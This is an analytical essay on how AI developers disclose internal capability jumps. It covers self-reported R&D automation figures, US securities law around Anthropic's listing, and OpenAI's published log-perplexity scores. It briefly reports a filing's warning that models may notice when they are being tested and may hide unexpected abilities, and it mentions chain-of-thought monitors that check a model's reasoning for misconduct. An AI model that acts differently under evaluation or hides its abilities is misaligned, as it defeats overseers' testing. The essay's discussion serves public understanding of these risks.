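Lean can't show how much of the work the model did. Alpöge wrote that he steered the project toward the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. OpenAI said that nearly every one of its manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math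 problems*. An investor assessing the model therefore has firm evidence of its output but only the developer's word about how much help it had.

In the Riemann announcement, Alpöge wrote that he had tried turning the proof into ordinary prose and reached more than 250,000 pages. News reports repeated the number, and on 23 November he admitted it was a joke and apologised. Anyone could check the proof, which was correct, but nobody could check the page count.

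The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis should have changed outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's models. In August the company had said it didn't expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that only a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky also argued that the methods should carry over to any skill a computer can test, including improving AI. That is a conjecture, because progress in AI research is much harder to score than a Lean proof.

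### Figures that developers publish about themselves

In May 2026 Anthropic promised to publish more detail on how AI tools had sped up its own work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described this as a promise to tell the public when the machine starts building itself. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* the following month, and in September it introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude performs.

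The index uses a scale designed by the research group Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI completes most of the task. Anthropic rated its own work from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It rated more than 90 percent of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

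OpenAI's main claim is that it met a goal it had set in public. In autumn 2025 it announced that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it declared that it had one "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A company that judges whether it has met its own deadline has an obvious reason to interpret the goal generously. The words "under human direction" matter because in October OpenAI's agents completed only 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours without help.

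| Figure | Who measured it | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Anthropic | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| OpenAI agents' unassisted success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | OpenAI | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| Eight-hour days of agent work per OpenAI researcher per day | OpenAI | 0.5, May 2026 | 5.7, October 2026 |
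| Yearly gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI for the earlier value, OpenAI for the later | 14 points, since late 2024 | 16.4 points, since August 2025 |

The first three rows measure how much work AI does, and the last measures how quickly models improve. Agent work at OpenAI rose elevenfold in five months, but OpenAI's rate of improvement was only about 17 percent above Epoch's estimate for the industry's best models. Some of the gain from the extra agent work may not have arrived yet. OpenAI also warned that its success rates could have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents.

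Measures of AI's share of a company's work can mislead because AI changes what work the company does. If engineers start asking agents for thousands of small scripts that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share of the code rises even though useful output barely changes. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called such measures "relatively useless" for this reason.

The starting date can also change a figure. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it estimated how much faster its models were improving on the Epoch index. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, the same scores gave a speed-up of 1.86 times if the new trend began with the earlier model Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6.

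A developer may want one figure to look high and another to look low. Anthropic reported that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive, which makes the model attractive to customers. It also estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold, which makes the model less alarming to governments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions both figures. Its rough guess is that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, so a true fourfold gain would already mean a large acceleration. If this guess is right, Anthropic's two figures are difficult to accept together.

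### The marketing objection

Some critics regard talk of dangerous unreleased models as advertising. A company that calls a model too dangerous to sell is also praising it, and gives itself an excuse not to let anyone test it. If the warning leads to strict rules, large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic's "safetyist" allies of wanting the government to control all the models and all the chips. An article reposted on Freedom Bunker quoted him and repeated the charge that the scares protect the leading companies from competitors.

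Journalists and academics have made milder versions of the argument. Axios called Anthropic's May promise "a positioning play" by a company whose brand depends on being the responsible one. Two mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, had accused OpenAI of using their ideas in its September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI denied. Lee suggested that OpenAI's manuscripts might help it move the conversation on to what AI can do.

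Developers have exaggerated their models' abilities. In October 2025 OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had instead found existing solutions that the person running a website of the problems didn't know about. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake after mathematicians and rivals criticised them. Experts could correct this claim quickly because the old papers were public, but nobody outside the company could do the same for a claim about an unreleased model's behaviour in internal tests.

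Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to the charge of positioning that the motive had always been to "tell the whole story", good and bad. His word counts for little because he has an interest in the matter. The people who spoke to Mills are better evidence, since they complained about their own employers. They feared that executives would put profit before safety, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. A marketing department would not choose that message, although the sources were anonymous and some may own shares whose value rises with a model's reputation.

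METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's speed-up above the company's own figure, which is also evidence against the idea that everything is hype.

The objection is strongest as a claim about motive, since a warning can be good for business and still be true. The Riemann proof makes it hard to argue that the unreleased models are ordinary, but it doesn't show that they are as hard to control as the companies' staff believe.

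### Customers who can't buy the best model

A business that builds its software around one developer's model expects to depend on that developer for years, so it cares about the next model as well as the current one. News of an internal jump may persuade it to commit early. Neither company has shown how many contracts it won this way, and there is no survey of customers comparable to the two surveys of OpenAI's staff.

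The same news may persuade other customers to wait. Suppose the current model is worth $10,000 a month to a customer and the next will be worth $15,000 but won't arrive for three months. If the contract ties the customer to the current model for a year, buying now is worth $120,000, while waiting for the new model is worth $135,000 over the same year. The customer waits, and the developer loses three months of sales. If the contract allows a switch, buying now is worth $165,000 and the customer has no reason to wait. Many AI customers pay for what they use and can change models at any time, so this cost of disclosure is probably small for most developers.

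If a developer announces a stronger model but refuses to sell it, customers gain nothing by waiting, so they may keep buying the current model until a rival offers something better. But they now know that their supplier has better tools than they do, and the supplier might use them to enter their market.

According to Mills, some insiders would go further and keep the strongest models inside the companies, selling only products built with them for business, science and mathematics. Customers could then judge the products but not test the models, and the developer would have one less reason to say how strong the models had become.

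## Securities law and a listed developer

Anthropic can choose what to tell its customers, but selling shares to the public gave it legal duties to investors. US securities law requires a company to disclose some of what it knows at certain times, mainly when it sells shares and when it files regular reports, and punishes misleading statements. The threat of punishment also gives a company a reason to say less, because lawyers can search any figure it discloses voluntarily for mistakes.

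### The registration statement

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the American public. First-time sellers usually file a Form S-1, which consists mostly of the prospectus for investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft. SEC staff comment on such drafts, and companies often revise them in reply. Anthropic confidentially amended its draft five times before filing publicly on 26 October, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

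AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic announced a price range on 10 November, exactly 15 days after the public filing. Anyone can compare the published versions to see which warnings the company added.

The final price was $83 a share. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold about 980 million shares, and that business partners bought another $26 billion privately. Some reports put the public sale at $94 billion instead of $81 billion because they included extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

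The SEC's Regulation S-K lists what the prospectus must contain. Item 105 requires the main factors that make the shares risky. Item 303 requires known trends and uncertainties, good or bad, that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. "Material" means important to a reasonable investor. Neither item requires benchmark scores or a list of unreleased models. Under these items, a company must report a capability jump only if it threatens the business or is likely to change the financial results materially.

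Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 enforces these requirements. Buyers can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a false statement of a material fact. They can also sue if it omitted a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't use that defense.

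Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price. Suppose Anthropic's shares were trading at $63 when investors sued. Buyers of all 980 million shares could claim up to $20 each, or $19.6 billion, and the company could reduce that total only by showing that something else had caused the fall.

This formula protects buyers against bad news. Someone who paid $83 a share has usually lost nothing if the company was concealing a model that would raise the share price. Section 11 therefore gives a developer a strong reason to disclose an internal capability jump that could lower the share price, for example by provoking strict regulation, and a much weaker reason to disclose one that would raise it.

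Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, so shares from the offering immediately mixed with others. Investors who bought on the exchange may struggle to prove that theirs came from the offering.

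### What Anthropic told investors

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages to risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compared this with 38 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. A long list is safe for the company because the law penalizes leaving out warnings but not including too many, yet it makes it hard for readers to tell which risks are imminent.

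Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, saying that near-future models could automate much of AI development, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic also warned that models could pass on to their successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

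Anthropic also presented the same process as its business plan, so investors learned that faster AI research is both a hazard and something the company is counting on. thezvi, who read the filing closely, concluded that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", Anthropic's label in its June essay for a future in which agents can build and train models. He also noted Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

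In a September draft of its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, and that it might discover them only after releasing the model and suffering a serious incident (quoted in Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It also warned that models may notice when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can show. A company can't disclose a jump it hasn't found, but this warning protects it if investors later complain that it missed one.

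In the filing, Anthropic also corrected a possible misreading of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had written in September that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models. Investors could have taken this as a forecast of fewer releases, which would matter because models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic told investors that his call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi quotes it. In the September draft, it had said that a continuous series of overlapping releases was inherent to staying at the frontier.

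A week after the public filing, Anthropic made its most specific statement about an internal jump. Its amendment of 2 November added a risk warning that the company "may imminently meet" the definition in its own safety policy of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the amended filing also put Claude's share of contributions to the company's code in September at more than 90 percent. In June the company had put it at more than 80 percent.

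METR published its review of Anthropic three days after the amendment and ten days after the first public filing. It estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times and listed three unreleased models. The warning in the amendment included no rate, and the passages that reporters quoted from the S-1 are about future models in general.

The two documents are consistent, because Anthropic's critical point is a doubling caused by AI, whereas METR's 1.9 measures the speed of progress, whatever its cause. Without the redacted evidence on causes, outsiders can't tell whether "may imminently" was a fair description on 2 November or an understatement. METR's report also helps Anthropic legally. It appeared almost two weeks before the shares were sold, so buyers would find it hard to claim that the company had hidden a speed-up they could read about in the news.

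### Silence and half-truths

When a company is not itself selling shares, investors rely mainly on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court decided how far the rule applies when a company says nothing.

A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international shipping rule was about to cut demand for it. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its reports. In 2018 it announced that customers had given up storage space, and its shares fell about 41 percent. Investors argued that Item 303 had required the company to disclose the risk.

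The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission can't support a private claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements. Investors need a half-truth, which is a statement that misled them because of what it left out. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake commits a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert. The Court contrasted this rule with Section 11, under which leaving out a required fact is enough. The SEC can still punish a company that ignores Item 303.

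A listed developer that says nothing about a capability jump therefore faces less risk of shareholder lawsuits than one that says a little. Investors may have a case if an executive tells a television interviewer that research is moving at its usual pace when that pace has just doubled, but they probably don't if she declines to discuss research. Vague boasts such as "exciting progress" are also fairly safe, since courts usually hold that no reasonable investor relies on them.

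A risk warning can also be a half-truth if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 the federal appeals court in San Francisco let shareholders pursue a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had warned that security flaws could harm its business, although its managers allegedly already knew of one in the Google+ social network. A developer takes a similar risk if it warns that AI "may" speed up its research when it knows this has already happened. The ruling gives Anthropic a reason to update its warnings whenever its internal measurements change.

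### The quiet period

Section 5 of the Securities Act restricts publicity around a share sale so that investors rely on the prospectus. Before the company files publicly, it may not offer the shares at all, and the SEC counts publicity that stirs up demand as an offer. After the filing, the company may make written offers only through the prospectus and a few approved forms. People call this the quiet period, though the SEC notes in its glossary that federal securities law doesn't define the term.

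Exceptions allow a developer planning to sell shares to make some public statements. Rule 135 allows a bare notice of the planned sale, and Anthropic relied on it in June. Rule 163A protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing if they don't mention the sale, and Rule 169 protects factual information of the kind the company regularly gives its customers.

Anthropic published a good deal about its research while it was preparing to list. Fortune (2026) reported on an essay about AI building itself, which the company released the week it submitted its draft. Anthropic then described Model 2 in August and introduced its R&D Automation Index in September. All three came more than 30 days before the public filing. The company also released two models on 9 November, the day before it announced the price range, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing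 Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

After Anthropic's listing, Zvi Mowshowitz wanted the company to publish a series of log-perplexity scores for its models, as OpenAI had done. He thought it "remarkably plausible" that securities law prevented this, because Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December and had to worry about Section 11. If the company already had the scores, investors might ask why they weren't in the S-1, and could then challenge every choice behind them. He said he didn't know how serious the risk was.

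The 14 December date is based on SEC Rule 174, which requires dealers to supply the prospectus for 25 days after newly listed shares go on sale, in this case from 19 November. During that time the company must keep the prospectus accurate, and it should add any material news it announces. This makes an announcement more work, and a first set of scores would fit poorly under the exceptions for information that a company regularly publishes. But the rule doesn't forbid Anthropic from publishing them.

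The Section 11 concern rests more on inference. The law covers what was true when the registration statement took effect, so scores measured in December can't create liability, but older scores might. thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspected that the unredacted METR report contains older scores but said he had no private information. Even if it does, investors would have to show that the scores were material, that the S-1 was misleading or incomplete without them, and that the omission helped push the shares below $83. Good scores would be unlikely to do that, though scores that frightened officials might. Congress also excluded statements made in connection with a first public offering from the legal protection it gives to companies' forecasts. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise Anthropic to wait.

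Anthropic's public explanations don't mention securities law. According to thezvi, the company has said it prefers capability tests to log-perplexity as a measure. It called the passages it removed from METR's report commercially sensitive. Microsoft has been listed for decades and published a score on OpenAI's test, so being listed does not in itself prevent disclosure, but Microsoft had no new offering to protect.

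The 25-day quiet period ends on 14 December, but investors can bring Section 11 claims for up to three years after the offering. If Anthropic publishes scores soon after 14 December, the quiet period will look like the reason for the delay. If it still hasn't published them well into 2027, fear of lawsuits or of helping rivals will be a better explanation.

### Private briefings and employees' shares

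Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, a listed company that deliberately gives material information to brokers, investment managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it must publish the information at the same time. If an executive reveals such information by accident, the company must publish it promptly, normally within 24 hours or before the New York Stock Exchange opens the next trading day, whichever is later.

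Regulation FD doesn't cover disclosures to outside reviewers or government agencies, and it exempts disclosures to people who promise to keep the information confidential. Anthropic can therefore go on showing METR its internal data, but it can no longer tell a few investors about an unreleased model informally and trust them to be discreet. Investors who promise confidentiality generally can't trade on what they learn, so many don't want to be told. Without the convenient option of telling a few investors informally, a listed developer is left to choose between telling the whole market and telling none of it.

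Employees who know about an unannounced jump can't legally buy or sell the company's shares while that information is material and not public, or tip off a friend who trades. Courts derive this ban on insider trading from Rule 10b-5, and the SEC can seek a penalty of up to three times the profit made or loss avoided.

The rule matters to Anthropic's staff because many could sell some shares immediately. The Tech Portal reported that most existing holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to 365, but the 10 percent allowance for other employees began on the first day. The founders also control 50.1 percent of the ordinary shareholder vote, so they have less reason than their staff to care about the share price this winter. This weakens the usual assumption in disclosure theory that a firm's managers want a high price now.

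Insiders may not know which way a capability jump will move the share price, because investors could welcome a stronger model or fear a government crackdown. The law bars an employee who knows the news from selling shares just before the public learns of a dangerous model, and also from buying before it learns of a breakthrough. Insiders can reduce the problem by adopting a written trading plan while they have no inside information. Ordinary employees must then wait 30 days before the first trade, and directors and officers must wait at least 90.

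The ban on insider trading can extend to other companies' shares. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat liable for insider trading because he bought options in a similar drug company after learning that Pfizer was about to buy his employer. His employer's trading policy covered other companies, which was important to the case. An AI researcher who learns that a new model needs far fewer chips could likewise risk liability by betting against a chip maker.

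### A jump in the middle of a quarter

Suppose a developer listed on Nasdaq learns on 14 May 2027 that its newest internal model has doubled the speed of its research. The developer has been public for less than a year, and its quarter ends on 30 June.

A listed developer doesn't have to report an internal capability jump to the SEC right away. Listed companies must report certain events on Form 8-K within four business days, such as a major acquisition, a change of chief executive or a material cyberattack. Research results aren't on the list, although a company may use the form to announce one voluntarily.

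Nasdaq requires listed companies to disclose material information promptly, and its rules list new products and discoveries among the likely examples. But a company may wait if it can keep the matter confidential and if publication would harm its plans. A developer worried about rivals could easily make that argument. The argument weakens if the news leaks or the shares move unusually, since the exchange may then press the company for an announcement.

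The first report the developer must file is its quarterly Form 10-Q. A newly listed company has 45 days after the quarter ends, so the report is due in mid-August, three months after the jump. The developer must describe any known trend that is reasonably likely to have a material effect on its revenue or costs, and any important change in its risks. It should probably report that AI is speeding up its research, that it expects to release models sooner or spend more on computing power, and that its safety work may not keep up.

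Managers have some discretion in deciding whether a capability jump is material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. Anthropic would find it hard to call a jump immaterial, since it earns most of its money from recent models. The same jump at Google DeepMind might make little difference to Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. Investors in a conglomerate can therefore learn less about a jump than investors in a company that sells only AI.

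A listed developer can keep the cause of a capability jump secret. No SEC form requires it to disclose a training method, and publishing the method would destroy its status as a trade secret. The company may say that new methods have improved its research without naming them, as long as the description doesn't mislead, but it can't protect the secret by denying that anything has changed.

A mining case shows how these duties fit together. In November 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur struck an exceptionally rich body of ore in Ontario. The company kept quiet for five months while it bought the surrounding land, and some of its staff bought shares. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that the company had a good business reason for silence, but held that insiders who knew of the find should not have traded. It also said that a press release playing down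 the discovery might have misled investors. A listed AI developer with a secret training method is in much the same position. It may stay silent while it exploits its lead, provided that its staff don't trade its shares and it doesn't issue a false denial.

The developer would lose its freedom to stay silent about the jump if it needed to raise money. Selling new shares to the public in June would require a prospectus, and Section 11 would apply to whatever the prospectus left out about the jump. Anthropic isn't under pressure to raise money. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it received the proceeds of its offering. About $70 billion of its purchase and lease commitments fall due within a year.

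Anthropic's actual reporting timetable allows an even longer silence than the invented one. Its S-1 already covered the third quarter of 2026, so its next compulsory report is the annual one, due by 31 March 2027. A capability jump on 1 December would not have to appear in a regular report for four months. Anthropic revealed its 2026 models sooner than that, within 14 weeks, so something other than the reporting calendar must have prompted the disclosures.

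### Developers without public shares

OpenAI has no listed shares, so it has more freedom over what to tell investors. It is still subject to the anti-fraud provisions of Rule 10b-5, which also cover private share sales.

| | Listed developer | Unlisted developer |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the jump | No SEC filing; Nasdaq asks for prompt news but allows delay | Nothing |
| At the end of the quarter | Must report material trends and changes in risk | Nothing |
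| Briefing selected investors | Only in confidence, or with simultaneous publication | Allowed, if the briefing doesn't mislead |
| Raising money | Public sale needs a full prospectus, with Section 11 liability | Private sale needs no registration; fraud is still illegal |
| Employees' shares | No trading on secret material news | The same ban, but few chances to trade |

According to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, OpenAI told investors in October that its growth had sped up after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. OpenAI declined to comment. A private company can tell prospective investors about an unreleased model in the same way, and the public may never hear of it.

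A private developer can also hide good news from its employees when it buys their shares. In 2011 the SEC accused the drug company Stiefel Laboratories of buying back stock from its staff at a low valuation without telling them that outside investors had offered far more. An AI company that bought back shares at a low valuation just after an unannounced breakthrough could face the same accusation.

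OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December 2026. Yeni Şafak reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called going public in 2026 "ill-advised" and that the company planned to watch how investors received its rival. The Paypers reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it would be ready in 2027. If OpenAI goes ahead, it will have to decide which internal measurements to include in its own S-1, and the log-perplexity scores it has already published will make it harder to leave out later ones.

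## What competitors learn from a disclosure

OpenAI published the log-perplexity scores of 13 models on 22 November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in his essay for the company, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the industry's need for shared safety measures was more important.

How much a disclosure hurts the developer depends on what rivals can do with the information. A rival may learn how far behind it is, that a capability is possible, or roughly how the developer achieved it. If the rival can use the developer's model, it can also train its own model on the outputs.

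### What a rival can use

Knowing that something is possible helps research managers choose among projects that mostly fail. Suppose a project costs $100 million, would be worth $300 million if it worked, and seems to have a one in four chance of working. Its expected value is $75 million, less than it costs, so the managers cancel it. If a competitor then shows that the idea works and the chance rises to one half, the expected value becomes $150 million and they go ahead.

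Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. Outsiders had assumed far more, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A smaller developer that had given up on matching Anthropic for lack of chips might now reconsider, though it would still have to find the efficient methods itself.

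A disclosure can show a rival how far behind it is, which helps it decide how much to change. Benchmarks already compare released models, but a rival that has matched the leader's product can learn from the leader's internal scores that it is still months behind the leader's unreleased models. The rival might respond by raising more money or by skipping safety tests to save time.

Even a disclosure that leaves out the method may contain clues to it. METR's redacted report on Anthropic still included a chart of capability scores. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each had the same date as a public model, and one reader inferred that each pair came from the same pretrained model (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). If so, later training produced the gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points within each pair, which equals about three weeks of progress at the current pace. This is a guess, but rivals can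 probably make better ones because they train such models themselves.

A rival probably gains most from a model's outputs. It can train its own model on another model's answers, which researchers call distillation, and copy some abilities without knowing how the original developer produced them. A rival can do this when the developer sells access to the model, but not when the developer only announces it. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts are outputs of an unreleased model, but they are a tiny training set compared with the answers a rival could buy from a model on sale.

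### Keeping the best model for research

Developers also distill their own models, so they may not need to sell the largest one. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis on Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic had promised customers but never delivered. SemiAnalysis claimed that the model had performed well and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data and help score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This account is uncertain, because Bloomberg and The Information had reported that the leading developers, including Anthropic, were disappointed with their recent large training runs.

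The prices make it plausible, though. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens (short pieces of text) for its older large model, Claude 3 Opus, and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If training can give the smaller model most of the larger one's abilities, few customers will pay five times as much for the larger one.

A model that speeds up research gives its developer a second reason to keep it to itself. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rival and has a new model that doubles the pace of its own research. If it doesn't sell access, in a year it makes 24 months of ordinary progress while the rival makes 12, so its lead grows from 6 months to 18. If it sells access and the rival's research speeds up by half, the rival makes 18 months of progress and the lead grows only to 12. To make up the six-month difference, the sales would have to pay for enough extra computing power to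 raise the developer's pace from 2 to 2.5 times the ordinary rate.

The numbers are invented, but a doubling is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR's researchers thought about 80 percent of the acceleration could come from greater use of AI in research, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). On that estimate, AI would add roughly nine months of ordinary progress to each year at Anthropic. A rival with access to the same models might get some of that benefit.

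Holding a model back can also put a developer at a disadvantage. Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding Mythos from February to June, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He seems to have meant Anthropic's lead among models that customers can buy. Its lead in internal models can grow during the same months. Anthropic needs both leads because sales fund its research.

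If a developer keeps a model for research, announcing it would tell rivals that such a model is worth building.

### OpenAI's scores

The scores OpenAI published measure a model before reinforcement learning. A language model predicts text one token at a time by giving each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the terms are 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 1.04. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.8, which means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

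OpenAI calculates the score on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki chose this sample because the company relies on it most to judge pretraining. He matched several scores with abilities that appeared at about the same time. The table's score of 0.732 comes from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the two companies' figures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The perplexities assume natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure.

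| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model in use when the mathematics results began | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 | None named |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but "transformative" |

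Pachocki argued that benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right, while this measure has stayed informative since before GPT-3. It also gives a warning early in training, before anyone knows what the model can do. He admitted that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and that he didn't know what to expect at 0.68 to 0.70.

He was most worried about AI improving pretraining. OpenAI's models had suddenly begun to solve open mathematics problems, and he thought a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He expected AI to help safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

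Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example he gave of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He also wanted shared rules for testing such models by the time developers first use them. Sam Altman backed the plan, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). But PYMNTS pointed out that Pachocki had not named a first limit or a date.

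### Weaknesses that OpenAI admitted

Pachocki listed four problems with his metric:

- Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, including the large gains from step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is unpredictable. Near that floor, small gains in score would go with large gains in ability.

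Comparison is also difficult because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln p of 200. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the scores per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of bytes in the passage instead would remove the difference. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi was concerned that the published scores may not correct for this. He also reported the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape was a measurement artifact. Thezvi doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had admitted its test sample was small.

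Companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted. Pachocki's stated position was that publishing them had a real downside but was worth it, so Nathan Calvin was wrong to take OpenAI's decision to publish as proof that the information "can't be that commercially sensitive". The downside also varies between companies, and is probably greatest for one whose scores would reveal a lead that rivals hadn't suspected.

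OpenAI may also have benefited. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggested that the company wanted to stay in the news and set the standard that others follow. A developer that sets the standard can pick one on which its own models do well.

### What outsiders worked out from the scores

Two days after the publication, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

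A rival can use this to forecast OpenAI's progress and get a rough date to plan around. If OpenAI kept improving by 0.156 a year from its November score of 0.732, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four months, by the end of March 2027. At the earlier rate, reaching these scores would have taken 17 to 28 months. The forecast assumes that a trend lasting less than a year will continue.

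The scores also contain clues to the cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) compared the bend in the graph with public statements. Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research paying off at once, and it was widely believed that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs in those years. The post suggested that OpenAI had fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then quickly scaled up, which could explain the bend without AI-driven research. It called this the explanation to beat but didn't claim to have proved it.

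Pachocki's essay partly supports this. In a footnote, he attributed the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power and in smaller part to automation, though he said AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Rivals therefore learned the general cause of OpenAI's gains from OpenAI and could estimate the timing from the graph, but the specific research results are still secret.

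### Microsoft and Anthropic reply

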